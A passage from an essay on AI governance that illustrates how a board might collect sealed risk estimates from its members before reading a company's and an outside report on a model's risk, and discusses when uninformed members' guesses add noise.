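| F | 60% | 35% | 50% | 55% | The company left out its newest models |
| G | 70% | 60% | 60% | 65% | The company has stopped hiring junior researchers |
| Median | 30% | 20% | 40% | 40% | |

With only the company's report, the median would have been 20% and the board would have treated the threshold as not crossed. Adding the outside report raises the median to 40%, so the board asks for the safeguards.

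The sealed round lets the chair see that F lowered her estimate by 25 points after reading the company's report, and ask her why. She explains that she had assumed the company's figure covered its unreleased models. On most boards, colleagues would have heard only her final 35% and taken her for a mild sceptic.

The discussion doesn't change the median, and members end up slightly further apart. This is acceptable because A and G are relying on different evidence and neither has been shown to be wrong. The minutes record the median, the range from 25% to 65%, and all seven reasons. Members also forecast whether the figure in the company's next report will be 2 or above, so that the secretary has a forecast to score.

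A real board that relied on the company's briefings might benefit much less from sealed estimates, because all seven could be close to 20% from the start.

### Do uninformed members just add noise?

The main objection to collecting members' estimates is that most directors know little about AI evaluation, so their guesses will make the board's judgement worse. Some evidence supports this. Federal Reserve policymakers did not improve their staff's inflation forecasts by adjusting them. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 study in which computer company staff and naval personnel answered questions over several Delphi rounds. They became more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. People who know nothing about a subject move towards the average of other people's guesses.

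The objection is strongest against a board that averages its members' first estimates with the company's and weights them all equally. Equal weighting is a bad idea because an imprecise estimate should get little weight, as in the earlier arithmetic on pooling. The board in the illustration does not use the sealed estimates in its decision. Members can defer to either report before giving their final answers, and the first round only shows who disagreed and how far each of them moved. A member with no view should be free to leave the first answer blank, since a forced guess may influence her later.

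First estimates are least useful for narrow technical questions, such as how many steps of a laboratory procedure a model can complete. A retired general or a former general counsel has no way to estimate that, so the board would do better to pay for another test. First estimates are more useful when members have relevant experience. The retired general may know how determined amateurs get hold of materials, and someone who has run a company may have a good idea whether managers will meet a deadline for fixing a safeguard. A secretary could ask members to name one relevant thing they know that did not come from the company, and skip the sealed round if nobody can.

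Research acceleration falls somewhere in between. Members can estimate it from public test scores, but their estimates could easily be too low, as other outsiders' estimates seem to have been in 2026. A first estimate is useful for deciding what to ask, but it doesn't justify overruling a well-informed report.

Board members have the clearest reason to write down their views first when they are deciding how much risk to accept. Evaluators can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but their expertise does not extend to how much risk the public should have to bear. Members lose no information by writing down their limit before they read the company's estimate, and they will notice if they later change the limit to fit it.
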